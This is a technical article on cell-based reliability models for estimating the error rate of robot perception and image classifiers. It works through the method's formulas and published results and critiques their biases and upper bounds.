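# Case studies of cell-based reliability models for robot perception and image classifiers

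## What does a cell-based reliability model estimate, and how?

A cell-based reliability model is a statistical method for estimating how often a machine-learned classifier will give wrong answers in use. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. An underwater robot, for example, may use one to label what its camera sees as a pipe, an oil barrel or a docking cage. The method divides the possible inputs into small regions, estimates how often the classifier errs in each, and averages the results, giving most weight to the regions the robot encounters most often. Zhao, Huang and colleagues published the first version in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). Dong, Huang and colleagues extended it to images and tried it on robots in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning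 Components in System Assurance* (2021). Both teams worked mainly at the University of Liverpool, with partners that included the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

A cell-based reliability model estimates how often a robot's classifier will be wrong once the robot is at work. A wrong label can steer a vehicle too close to the equipment it is inspecting, so whoever approves the mission needs to compare the error rate with the risk they are prepared to accept. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains why a learned component needs its own error estimate. Safety standards treat ordinary software as deterministic, with design faults that a careful development process is supposed to remove. A learned classifier is a statistical model fitted to data, and it will err at some rate even when the code runs exactly as written. The paper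 concludes that engineers should assign the classifier a share of the dangerous random failures that the system's safety level allows, which requires an estimate of its error rate.

### The misclassification probability

The quantity that the method estimates is the misclassification probability, or pmi (short for "probability of misclassification per random input"). It is the probability that the classifier mislabels the next input, when inputs arrive as they do in use. Dong and colleagues write it as λ and define it as

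λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx, taken over all x in X.

Here X is the set of all possible inputs and x is one of them. I(x) equals 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the classifier receives in use.

The operational profile comes from conventional software engineering. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, defined it as a specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies. They advised testers to choose test cases in proportion to those frequencies. The tester can then state, with a given level of confidence, that the program has, for example, a probability of at least 0.995 of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without failure.

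Pmi closely resembles a measure that safety engineers already use, the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Pfd suits equipment that acts only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant. For software in continuous control, such as flight control, engineers instead count failures per unit of time. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that pfd suits image classifiers, because each camera image is a separate demand. They showed that if every error counts as 1 and every correct answer as 0, a classifier's average error under the operational profile equals the pfd of IEC 61508, the basic international standard on functional safety. Pmi is that quantity renamed for classifiers. It can be read as the share of errors in an endless series of independently chosen inputs, though this is an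 idealisation because consecutive frames from one camera are not independent.

Under this definition, pmi depends on both the classifier and its use. The same network can have a much higher pmi in murky water than in clear water. An analyst can also narrow I(x) to the errors that matter for safety, such as a red light labelled green, and leave out those that only cause delays.

### Why test accuracy and robustness each leave a gap

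Developers usually report accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples held back from training. Zhao and colleagues pointed out in their 2021 paper that the error rate on a test set is an estimate of pmi, but a good one only if the test set resembles the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Developers often collect similar amounts of data for each class so that the model learns all of them, but in use some classes usually appear more often than others. Developers also need about 3,000 independently drawn inputs, all classified correctly, to claim with 95% confidence that pmi is below one in a thousand, and about 30,000 to claim that it is below one in ten thousand. Finally, a test set covers only single points, and a neural network can change its answer after a tiny alteration to an input it had classified correctly.

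Research on robustness deals with those alterations. A classifier is robust at an input if its answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance. The set of those nearby inputs is called a norm ball, and the input at its centre is called the seed. Much of this work checks whether the ball contains any input that changes the answer. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed measuring the proportion of such inputs instead. They argued that a network large enough to be useful will almost never be perfectly robust, and that most applications can tolerate some risk.

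A proportion of this kind does not measure reliability, because robustness means giving a constant answer, and a constant answer can be wrong. Dong and colleagues give the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly robust but useless. They instead compare each answer in the region with the true label. The share of inputs in a region that the model gets wrong is the cell error rate, which the papers call "unastuteness". The term derives from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) called a classifier astute at a point if it gives the right label everywhere in the surrounding ball. The Liverpool papers relax that standard by measuring the share of wrong answers, so a ball with one wrong answer in a million, which fails Yang's test, has a cell error rate of one in a million.

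In *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, slides for a September 2021 project workshop, Zhao (2021) gave two reasons for combining the two kinds of evidence: reliability depends on how people use the software, and deep learning is known to lack robustness. The papers summarise this as reliability = generalisability × robustness, but they compute a weighted average, in four steps, rather than that product.

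### The four steps

The group worked out the steps on a deliberately simple problem from a 2021 competition for student teams, held by Siemens Mobility, a maker of trains and signalling. An "Assessor" chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution over the square, draws some points at random, and labels each one red if it lies in the region and green if it does not. A "Safety Expert" must train a classifier on those points and then give a justified upper bound on the probability that it mislabels the next one. Siemens suggested that a bound of one in a thousand or lower could be enough for safety-related uses, and that safety-critical uses need much lower figures. It also asked entrants to state and justify every assumption. The pattern is easy to learn in two dimensions, but it is hard to justify a bound reliable enough for uses where lives are at risk.

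The first step is to divide the input space into m small regions, called cells. Each cell must have a single true label so that there is a fixed answer to score the classifier against, which means the cells must be smaller than the gap between classes. Yang and colleagues measured this gap on four image collections, defining the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest gap between training images of different classes was 0.737 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They call data r-separated if any two examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. The largest r that satisfies this is half the smallest gap, which is 0.369 for MNIST and 0.106 for CIFAR-10, and Dong and colleagues use these values as the separation distance for images. Balls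 of radius less than r around two differently labelled images cannot overlap.

Both Liverpool papers state that r is three to seven times the size of the alterations usual in robustness research. In Yang's data, that ratio is for the full gap, 2r. The radius r is still larger than the usual alteration, but by a factor of 3.7 on MNIST, 3.4 on CIFAR-10 and only about 1.5 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Yang and colleagues also cautioned that they had measured existing data sets and could not determine the distributions behind them. They excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images from two of the four data sets.

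On the Siemens square, Dong and colleagues computed the smallest distance between differently labelled points, 0.004013, and chose square cells with sides of 0.004. This gives a 250 × 250 grid of 62,500 cells.

**Estimating each cell's share of use.** The second step estimates Opᵢ, the probability that the next input falls in cell i. The method uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up into a density:

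Ôp(x) = (1/nh) Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ)/h).

X₁ to Xₙ are the n data points, K is the shape of the bump (for the square, a bell curve), and h is its width, which the group tunes by cross-validation. The printed formula is for one dimension; in d dimensions the divisor is nhᵈ. Because the cells are tiny and equal in size, the density at a cell's centre times the cell's volume, here 0.000016, approximates Opᵢ well. To estimate the density's uncertainty, the group resamples the data with replacement many times, refits the density each time, and takes the variance of the results. None of this requires labels, so the data can be raw recordings from earlier missions or from simulation.

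**Estimating each cell's error rate.** The third step estimates λᵢ, the cell error rate of cell i, and begins by settling the cell's true label. If the cell contains labelled data that agree, their label becomes the cell's. If it contains data with conflicting labels, the cell straddles a class boundary, and the method sets its error rate to 1, the worst possible value. Where a cell contains no data, the classifier itself labels random points from the cell and the majority answer counts as the truth. With the label yᵢ fixed, the method draws n random points from the cell and counts errors:

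λ̂ᵢ = (number of points that the classifier does not label yᵢ) / n.

The hat marks an estimate. Its variance is the usual one for a sample proportion, λ̂ᵢ(1 − λ̂ᵢ)/(n − 1).

**Combining the cells.** The last step is the weighted sum that gives the method its character:

λ = Σᵢ Opᵢ λᵢ, with i running from 1 to m.

Both factors are estimates, so the result has a mean and a variance. With E for the mean and V for the variance of an estimate,

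E[λ] = Σᵢ E[λᵢ] E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = Σᵢ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] ).

Treating λ as roughly normally distributed gives an upper bound, Ub = E[λ] + z √V[λ], where z depends on the confidence required. Dong and colleagues report bounds at 97.5% confidence, for which z is 1.96. This is the full-grid version of the method, which evaluates every cell.

### A worked example

Suppose that an input space has just three cells.

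| Cell | Share of use (Opᵢ) | Error rate (λᵢ) | Contribution (Opᵢ λᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.0020 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0200 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | 0.0227 |

Pmi is 0.0227, or about one error in 44 inputs, and nearly nine tenths of it comes from cell C, even though few inputs fall there. The equal-weight average (ACU in the papers, for "average cell unastuteness") ignores the operational profile. It is (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.2)/3, or 0.070, about three times pmi. The two figures are equal when inputs are spread evenly over the cells. If the robot moves to a site where cell A receives 0.5 of the inputs and cell C receives 0.3, pmi rises to 0.0625, while the classifier and its equal-weight average do not change.

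The variance formula shows where more data would help. If each error rate is estimated from 1,000 random points and the shares are known exactly, the upper bound is 0.026. If instead each share has a standard error of 0.02, the bound rises to 0.031. Most of the variance then comes from uncertainty about how often cell C occurs, so further testing of the classifier would hardly reduce the variance.

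### The sampled version for images

A full grid is impossible for images. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 pixels, so even splitting each pixel's range in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, a 237-digit number. Almost all of these cells would contain visual noise that no camera will record. Dong and colleagues therefore changed three of the steps.

They estimate the operational profile in a latent space, a compressed description of the images with few dimensions. They learn this space with a variational auto-encoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder reduces each image to a list of eight or sixteen numbers and a decoder rebuilds an image from the list. They reasoned that an image's label depends on its features rather than its individual pixels, and that a data set of ordinary size is enough to estimate a density over eight numbers.

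Error rates still have to be estimated in the pixel space, because the classifier operates on pixels. The decoder turns each compressed data point back into a clean image. All images that differ from this image by at most ε in every pixel form a norm ball, which serves as a cell. The radius ε is smaller than the separation distance. Each ball takes its true label from its seed, and its weight wᵢ is the estimated density at the matching point in the latent space. A data set of n images yields n balls.

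Errors inside a ball can be so rare that plain random sampling would find none. The group therefore used adaptive multi-level splitting, a method borrowed from Webb and colleagues. It scores each input in the ball as the network's highest output for a wrong label minus its output for the right one, so a score of zero or more means an error. The procedure draws a batch of random inputs, keeps the tenth with the highest scores, and refills the batch with copies of those inputs. It moves the copies about at random without letting their scores drop below the cutoff for that tenth, then repeats the selection. The estimated probability of an error is the product of the fractions kept in each round and the fraction of errors in the last. Three rounds that each keep a tenth, followed by a last round in which four tenths of the inputs are errors, give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0004. If the running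 product falls below a preset floor, the procedure stops and returns zero.

Evaluating all n balls would still take too long, so the sampled version draws k of them at random, with replacement, and takes a weighted average:

E[λ] = Σ wᵢ E[λᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

V[λ] = (1/(k − 1)) × ( Σ wᵢ E[λᵢ]² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]² ).

The sums run over the k balls drawn. This variance measures how much error rates differ from ball to ball, and it shrinks as k grows. If the three cells of the example were balls, each drawn once, the estimate would again be 0.0227, but the upper bound would be 0.105. Drawing each a hundred times would lower the bound to 0.029. Zhao and colleagues had used a cruder rule in the 2021 workshop paper. They ranked the cells of the latent space by density and evaluated only the top k. They suggested giving the remaining cells either the worst-case value of 1 or an average of the cells already tested.

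A random draw from data that already follow the operational profile picks each kind of image in proportion to how often it occurs. The newer estimator then multiplies by the density, which favours the common kinds a second time. Its formula estimates pmi correctly when the seeds are spread evenly across the inputs that can occur. When the seeds are drawn from actual use, the estimate is biased towards the error rates of the most crowded regions, and a simple average over the balls would be closer to pmi.

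### The seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions. In plain words they are:

1. Every real classification problem has a separation distance, and the existing data are enough to estimate it.
2. The data set represents the operational profile, as a random sample of the inputs met in use would.
3. All inputs in a cell smaller than the separation distance share one true label.
4. In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing.
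5. Within a cell, all inputs are equally likely.
6. The cell error rates and the cells' shares of use are unknown quantities independent of one another.
7. In the sampled version, the random choice of the k balls is the main source of uncertainty, and doubt about each ball's own error rate and weight is negligible.

The fourth assumption justifies the majority vote in empty cells. The sampled version does not need it because every ball has a labelled seed. Under the sixth assumption, the full grid's variance formula can leave out correlations between cells. The first six assumptions appear in a different order in the 2021 workshop paper, and the seventh was introduced with the weighted average over sampled balls.

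### Where the method came from

The idea goes back to an illustration in the 2020 safety framework by Zhao and colleagues, which represents inputs as points on a line. Around each point, a formal verification tool proves that the network's answer stays constant up to some distance, giving a safe interval. If use is spread evenly along the line, the chance of an error is at most the fraction of the line outside the safe intervals. The assessor holds this bound with less than 100% confidence because the tool may have faults and neighbouring inputs may not share a label. The assessor then updates this partial belief with records of failure-free operation, using conservative Bayesian inference, which assumes the least favourable prior distribution consistent with the belief. The 2021 model replaced the proofs with sampled error rates and the even spread with an estimated operational profile.

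The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme and Dstl helped fund the work. Dstl's funding came through SOLITUDE, a project on safety arguments for underwater vehicles with learned components. According to the University of Liverpool's *SOLITUDE* page, the project ran from 2020 to 2022 under computer scientist Xiaowei Huang, with partners at Heriot-Watt University, the National Oceanography Centre and safety consultancy Adelard. The team planned to demonstrate the safety argument on two real vehicles, a BlueROV and a Saab Seaeye Falcon.

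## What did the method report where every cell could be checked?

In two dimensions a computer can work through every cell of the grid, so it only has to sample points inside cells. Dong and colleagues ran this full-grid version on three synthetic problems, and Zhao and colleagues had already published the same results in 2021. One problem is the Siemens square, the running example in both papers. The other two data sets, DS-1 and DS-2, also consist of labelled points in a square, sparse in DS-1 and dense in DS-2. The classifiers were random forests, which take the majority answer of many decision trees. Each tree cuts the square into rectangular blocks and gives one answer per block.

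| | Siemens example | DS-1 | DS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated separation distance | 0.004013 | 0.004392 | 0.002001 |
| Cells | 250 × 250 | 250 × 250 | 500 × 500 |
| Training error | 0.0005 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Equal-weight average (ACU) | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Pmi | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed 97.5% upper bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |

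For the Siemens example, the estimate is about one error in 204 inputs. That is nearly five times the rate of one in a thousand that Siemens thought might be acceptable for safety-related uses, though Dong and colleagues counted both kinds of error, not just the dangerous one, a red point labelled green. None of the 32 entries in the competition supported a bound of one in a thousand either.

Weighting by use raised the Siemens figure from 0.002982 to 0.004891, a factor of 1.64, so the errors lie where inputs are, on average, 1.64 times as common as they would be if spread evenly. Dong and colleagues explain that the forest makes most of its mistakes close to the boundary between red and green, which runs near the middle of the square, where the estimated operational profile is also densest. Weighting adds only 3% in DS-1, where the profile is fairly flat, and 11% in DS-2. The weighting therefore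 works as designed, but the comparison with test error is harder to explain.

### The gap with test error

If the test points follow the operational profile, test error and pmi estimate the same number, as Zhao and colleagues pointed out. Yet test error is 3.7 times pmi in the Siemens example and 9.7 times pmi in DS-1. The two are close only in DS-2, where test error is 1.5 times pmi.

Dong and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the classifiers are robust. They argue that models trained on such simple data resist small changes well, so the equal-weight average comes out below test error, and pmi finds "a middle point" between them. This cannot be right if the test data follow the profile, because pmi and test error would then estimate the same probability and, if both are sound, should differ only by chance. Pmi counts every wrong answer, including those that the classifier gives consistently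 across a whole region. The cells cover the entire square, so a region where the classifier gets test points wrong should also add to the cell error rates.

Chance is an unlikely explanation, although Dong and colleagues do not give the sizes of the test sets. A test error that rounds to 0.0180 requires at least 111 test points, two of them misclassified. If the true rate were 0.0049, a test of that size would produce two or more errors about one time in ten, and a test of 500 points would produce the required nine or more about one time in a thousand. For DS-1, a true rate of 0.0083 would produce four or more errors in 50 test points about one time in a thousand, and eight or more in 100 about twice in a million. Chance could therefore account for the first two gaps only if the test sets were tiny, but it could account for the DS-2 gap with up to about 2,800 test points.

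The gap might instead arise because the test points came from a different distribution. Siemens gave each team labelled data sets of points drawn at random from a single distribution, so a random part held back for testing would follow that distribution too. If the group had spread its test points evenly over the square, test error would estimate the equal-weight average, and the Siemens gap would widen from a factor of 3.7 to 6. A test set concentrated near the class boundary would produce a gap in the right direction, but neither paper describes such a test set.

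The density estimate is another possible cause of the low pmi. For the Siemens example, the group used cross-validation to choose bell-shaped bumps with a standard deviation of 0.2, a fifth of the square's side. Bumps that wide flatten any narrower peak in the profile. They also put some of the weight outside the square, about 29% if the data are evenly spread, and the published steps do not rescale the remaining shares to sum to one. Both effects can lower pmi, but probably not by enough to explain the gap from the test error. For weighting alone to raise the equal-weight average to the test error, the errors in the Siemens example would have to lie where inputs are six times as common as average, and cross-validation should have chosen narrower bumps for such concentrated data. In DS-1 the factor would have to be ten, although Dong and colleagues call that data set's profile relatively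 flat.

### Cells labelled by the classifier's own vote

The most likely cause is how the method assigns a true label to an empty cell. The Siemens grid has 62,500 cells, so even 10,000 data points would leave at least 84% of them empty. In each empty cell, the method takes the forest's majority answer as the true label. With two classes, the estimated error rate of an empty cell therefore can't exceed one half, and it is zero if the forest gives the same answer throughout the cell, even when that answer is wrong.

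A made-up case shows how much this can hide. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly and that the true boundary is a vertical line at 0.500, with red to the left and green to the right. A classifier puts its boundary at 0.521 instead. It mislabels everything in a strip 0.021 wide, so its true pmi is 0.021. If every cell is empty, the method sees something else:

- Five columns of cells, from 0.500 to 0.520, are wholly wrong. The classifier calls every point in them red, the vote confirms red, and all 1,250 cells receive an error rate of zero.
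- The next column, from 0.520 to 0.524, contains the classifier's own boundary. A quarter of each cell is called red and the rest green, so green wins the vote and each of the 250 cells receives an error rate of 0.25.
- All other cells receive zero, correctly.

The estimate is 250 × 0.25 / 62,500 = 0.001, one twenty-first of the true value.

In empty cells, the method therefore measures the length of the classifier's boundary multiplied by the width of a cell. A straight cut at a random position leaves, on average, a quarter of each cell it crosses on the minority side. With cells half as wide, the method would report about half as many errors for the same classifier, although its true pmi would be unchanged. On the Siemens grid, horizontal and vertical boundaries with a total length of three times the square's side would produce an equal-weight average of about 0.003, even if no wrong label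 were detected. The printed average is 0.002982. The match may be a coincidence, since the table does not separate empty cells from the others, but the calculation shows that the vote alone can produce figures of this size.

Labelled data correct the error only in the cells where they fall. If 2,000 evenly spread labelled points were added to the made-up case, about 40 would land in the five wrong columns. Each would show that one cell is wholly wrong, but together they would raise the estimate by only about 0.0006. The estimate might rise even less if the labelled points were the ones used in training, because the forest fits those almost perfectly (its training error in the Siemens example is 0.0005). An assessor could avoid the vote by averaging only over cells that contain labelled data the classifier has not seen. With cells this small, though, the result would be close to an ordinary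 test error on the same points.

The vote depends on the fourth assumption, that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, and in the made-up case this is false in exactly the 1,250 cells that matter. An assessor who could show that it held in each cell would already know that the classifier was not mostly wrong in any of them, which is a large part of what the assessment is meant to find out. Dong and colleagues connect the assumption to the oracle problem, the lack of an independent source of correct answers in software testing, and hope that later research will relax it. Until then, the estimate in an empty cell measures only robustness. A classifier that gave the same answer everywhere, which they used to show why robustness is not enough, would score zero, the best possible score, in every empty cell.

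More data would not fill the grid either. Siemens stated that the classes do not overlap, but they can still touch, in which case there is no separation distance to find. If a straight line divides a unit square into two classes with no gap between them, and about 4,000 points are spread evenly over the square, the closest two points from different classes would typically be roughly 0.004 apart. The estimated distance then depends on the amount of data and shrinks as data accumulate, as it did in the dense DS-2. If the classes touch, halving the distance takes about 2.8 times as much data but quadruples the number of cells, so the share of cells containing data falls.

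The rule that sets the error rate to 1 in cells with conflicting labels offers little protection here, because the group made the cells narrower than the smallest distance between differently labelled points. If that distance is the larger of the differences in the two coordinates, which is how the papers measure cell size, no cell can contain conflicting labels from the data used to set the grid, and the rule would apply only once new data arrived.

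The closer agreement in DS-2, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the richness of the data, fits this explanation. Dense data also bring a forest's boundary nearer to the true one, which leaves fewer cells wholly wrong and so fewer errors that the vote can miss. One could check this directly by taking a problem whose labelling rule is known, drawing a million fresh points from its distribution, and counting the classifier's errors. Outsiders cannot run that check on the running example because Siemens did not publish the process that generated its points.

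### The printed upper bounds

The upper bounds in the table are very close to the estimates. For the Siemens example, the bound is only 0.000008 (0.16%) above pmi. The bounds are also inconsistent with the variances printed beside them. The method's formula adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the estimate, but the printed bounds match, to within rounding, the estimate plus 1.96 times the value in the variance column.

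| | Siemens example | DS-1 | DS-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pmi | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Figure printed as the variance | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Bound if that figure is a variance | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |
| Bound if it is a standard deviation | 0.004899 | 0.008317 | 0.005253 |
| Printed bound | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |

Either the column holds standard deviations under the wrong heading, or the group left out the square root. The heading is probably wrong, and the bounds probably follow the stated formula. The workshop paper and the journal version print the same figures, so comparing them doesn't help, but the size of the figures nearly settles the question. Each cell's contribution to the variance depends on the square of its share of use or on the variance of that share, and both are tiny. With bumps as wide as 0.2, no cell's estimated share can exceed about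 0.00006. Even with only two random points per cell and a single data point behind the density, the formula could not give a variance as high as 0.000001 for the Siemens example. With 1,000 random points per cell and 2,000 data points, it would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.00002. The printed 0.000004 is therefore too large to be the variance but plausible as the standard deviation.

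Even correctly calculated bounds are too narrow here, because the sixth assumption, that all the estimates are independent, does not hold. A bump with a standard deviation of 0.2 is 50 cells wide, so each data point raises the estimated shares of thousands of neighbouring cells together. If the sample happens to contain too few points near the middle of the square, the method underestimates the shares of all the cells there, and those errors do not cancel as independent ones would.

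The size of the effect can be approximated because the density is a sum of bumps, which makes the pmi estimate an average over the data points. Each point contributes the error rate around it, smoothed by its bump. The standard error is the spread of these smoothed rates divided by the square root of the number of points. If the spread is half the mean, the standard error is about 0.000055 with 2,000 points, roughly fourteen times the printed figure, and about six times the printed figure with 10,000 points.

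This correction would raise the Siemens bound only from 0.0049 to 0.0050, still far below the test error of 0.0180. Treating the column as variances gives a higher bound of 0.0088, which is also below the test error. In DS-1, the same treatment gives a bound of 0.0156, against a test error of 0.0800. The bound accounts for chance in the sampled points and in the density, but not for wrong labels in empty cells, which lower the estimate however many points the assessor draws.

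## What did the method report on image benchmarks?

A full grid is impossible for images, so the group tried one procedure in the 2021 workshop paper and another in the journal version. It used two public benchmarks, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The journal version describes the MNIST classifier as a network with a single hidden layer and about 200,000 adjustable weights. The CIFAR-10 classifier follows a design called Deep Layer Aggregation and has about 15 million weights. Both are small by current standards, so the results are of interest mainly as a test of the estimation method. The group had no use in mind for either classifier, so it substituted the density of each dataset for the operational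 profile.

### Two procedures and their estimates

In the workshop paper, Zhao and colleagues evaluated the most probable cells of the latent space, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They reported a pmi of 0.0365 and an equal-weight average of 0.1066 for MNIST, and 0.2344 and 0.2381 for CIFAR-10, with no variance for either dataset. Because MNIST has only 70,000 images, at least 100,000 of its 170,000 cells contained no data. If the group labelled those cells by the classifier's own vote, as it did on the Siemens square, the estimate measures the classifier's consistency rather than its correctness in more than half of the cells.

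In the journal version, Dong and colleagues replaced the latent cells with norm balls around decoded data points. They set the radius at 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, below the separation distances of 0.369 and 0.106. For each dataset, they also trained a second network by adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. They altered each image with projected gradient descent (PGD), taking ten steps of 2/255 of the pixel range, each in a direction that increased the network's training loss. The altered images replaced all the originals in training.

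| Version | Classifier | Test error | Pmi | Pmi ÷ test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.0365 | 1.6 |
| Workshop | CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0853 | 0.2344 | 2.7 |
| Journal | MNIST, normal training | 0.0235 | 0.000474 | 0.02 |
| Journal | MNIST, adversarial training | 0.0212 | 0.000177 | 0.008 |
| Journal | CIFAR-10, normal training | 0.0854 | 0.3152 | 3.7 |
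| Journal | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 0.1628 | 0.0968 | 0.6 |

The estimate for the normally trained MNIST network fell by a factor of 77 from one paper to the next. Both papers report the same training error (0.0051) and test error (0.0235) for it, so they probably assessed the same network. The CIFAR-10 estimate rose by about a third, although the errors reported for that network barely differ between the papers.

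The newer MNIST figures are also hard to reconcile with the test results, and the gaps are too large to be explained by chance. A pmi of 0.000474 implies about five errors on the 10,000 test images, but the network made 235. The estimate for the adversarially trained network implies about two errors, but that network made 212.

### Where the 77-fold fall comes from

The journal version moved the cells from the latent space to the pixel space. Shifting a point within a latent cell and decoding it changes features of the digit, such as its slant or thickness, while shifting a point within a pixel ball adds noise to each pixel separately and leaves the digit as it was. The cell sizes in the two papers are therefore not comparable, even though the group based both on a separation distance. The journal version also gives every ball the label of its seed and draws data points at random, whereas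 the workshop paper took the densest cells. Its weights belong to individual images and are far more uneven than before.

The equal-weight averages help separate the effect of the weights from that of the other changes. In the workshop paper, weighting lowered the MNIST estimate from 0.1066 to 0.0365, a factor of 2.9. Dong and colleagues plot their equal-weight averages without printing the values, but they state that the average for the normally trained MNIST network settled above its test error of 0.0235. Weighting then lowered the estimate to 0.000474, a factor of at least 50. The equal-weight average was at most 4.5 times lower than in the workshop paper. The stronger effect of the weights therefore accounts for a factor of at least 17 in the 77-fold fall in the weighted estimate between the two papers, and the new balls, seeds and labels together account for the remaining factor of 4.5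 or less.

Dong and colleagues attributed the difference between the two averages to a very "unbalanced" operational profile. On that reading, most digits in use are common, easy kinds that the classifier seldom gets wrong. But if the test images follow the same profile, most of them should be easy too, and the test error should also be low. The decoder's images are cleaner than the originals and may be easier to classify, but this is no better an explanation, because the equal-weight average uses the same decoded images and still exceeds the test error.

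### Density counted twice

A better explanation is the estimator's double weighting, which favours common images once when it draws the seeds and again when it weights them by density. Neither paper discusses the problem, but it follows from the weighted formula and the assumption that the data represent the operational profile. Let p(x) be the density of that profile and λ(x) the error rate of the ball around x, so that pmi is ∫ p(x) λ(x) dx. As the number of balls grows, the sampled estimate tends to

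∫ p(x)² λ(x) dx / ∫ p(x)² dx.

This limit minus pmi equals the covariance of density and error rate over inputs as they occur in use, divided by the mean density. The estimate is too low if errors are concentrated among unusual inputs, which makes the covariance negative, and too high if they are concentrated among common inputs.

Suppose that 90% of inputs come from one region, where the error rate is 0.001, and 10% from another region of equal volume, where it is 0.1. True pmi is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.0109. A random draw of seeds also takes 90% from the first region, and the formula then gives each of those seeds nine times the weight of a seed from the second. The estimate tends to

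(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.0022,

about a fifth of the true value. A simple average over the same seeds gives 0.0109.

Seeds drawn from a density q should be weighted by p/q, where p is the density of inputs in real missions. This is the same as weighting by p only when the seeds are spread evenly. An assessor with a balanced training set and a separate recording of real missions could estimate q from the training set and p from the recording. Dong and colleagues fitted one density to the collection that also supplied the seeds, so p and q are the same and every weight should be 1.

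They describe their formula as an unbiased estimator of a weighted average, citing a textbook on data analysis. For a large sample, it approaches the weighted average over all the balls built from the data set, but that average differs from pmi. They warn that the choice of balls can introduce bias and recommend checking it by conventional means, but they do not mention the bias caused by the difference from pmi.

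The latent space makes the weights more extreme. On the Siemens square all cells have the same volume, so density is proportional to a cell's share of use. Norm balls have equal size in the pixel space, but their size in the latent space depends on how the encoder arranges the images. Suppose the digits 1 and 8 are equally common, and the encoder spreads the 1s half as widely as the 8s along each of eight dimensions. The density around a 1 is then 2⁸, or 256, times the density around an 8. In an estimate based on these two digits, the 8s would get less than half a percent of the weight, although they make up half the inputs. With sixteen dimensions the density ratio would be 65,536.

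The published results fit this account reasonably well. If the seeds follow the profile, the equal-weight average is the one that estimates pmi, and for the normally trained MNIST network it is above the test error and far above the published pmi. Dong and colleagues report that the CIFAR-10 weights are flatter and that the two averages are closer there, as the formula predicts. Their code is public, so this could be checked directly by drawing seeds only from the test images, setting all weights to 1 and comparing the result with the test error.

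### The uncertainty of a weighted average

Uneven weights also affect the upper bound. The variance formula divides by k − 1, where k is the number of balls, as if each ball contributed equally. The effective number of balls is closer to (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². If 100 of 10,000 balls split 90% of the weight equally and the other 9,900 split the rest equally, the effective number is about 123. When weights and error rates are unrelated, the formula then gives a variance about 81 times too small and a margin about nine times too narrow.

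In the two-region example, the formula happens to overstate the spread because the high error rates have low weights. Even so, with 1,000 balls the 97.5% upper bound would be about 0.0029, well below the true pmi of 0.0109, because the margin is added to an estimate that is too low.

On MNIST, Dong and colleagues observed that uneven weights made the variance oscillate as they added balls and kept the upper bound relatively loose. A single heavily weighted ball can shift the whole estimate, so the computed variance depends on whether the sample includes one.

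They defend their seventh assumption, that the choice of balls is the main source of uncertainty, for cases where k, the number of balls sampled, is much smaller than the number available. Their final estimates use 70,000 balls for MNIST, which has 70,000 images, and 25,000 for CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 images. Once a sample approaches the size of the whole collection, drawing more balls adds little. The remaining uncertainty comes from the collection itself, the density estimate and the error rates within balls, none of which the variance formula includes.

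### One image, three tools

To show how a cell error rate differs from other measures of robustness, Dong and colleagues also applied two other tools to one seed per network. DeepFool, an attack algorithm, searches for the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer. ERAN, a formal verifier, uses a technique called AI2 to compute a region containing every output the network could produce for inputs in the ball. If the right label has the highest score throughout that region, this proves that the ball contains no errors.

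| Classifier | Ball radius | Cell error rate | Smallest alteration DeepFool found | ERAN proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 0.3 | 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.3151 | None |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.3 | 1.93 × 10⁻²² | 0.7912 | None |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 0.1 | 0.4177 | 0.0189 | None |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1 | 1.92 × 10⁻²² | 0.2145 | None |

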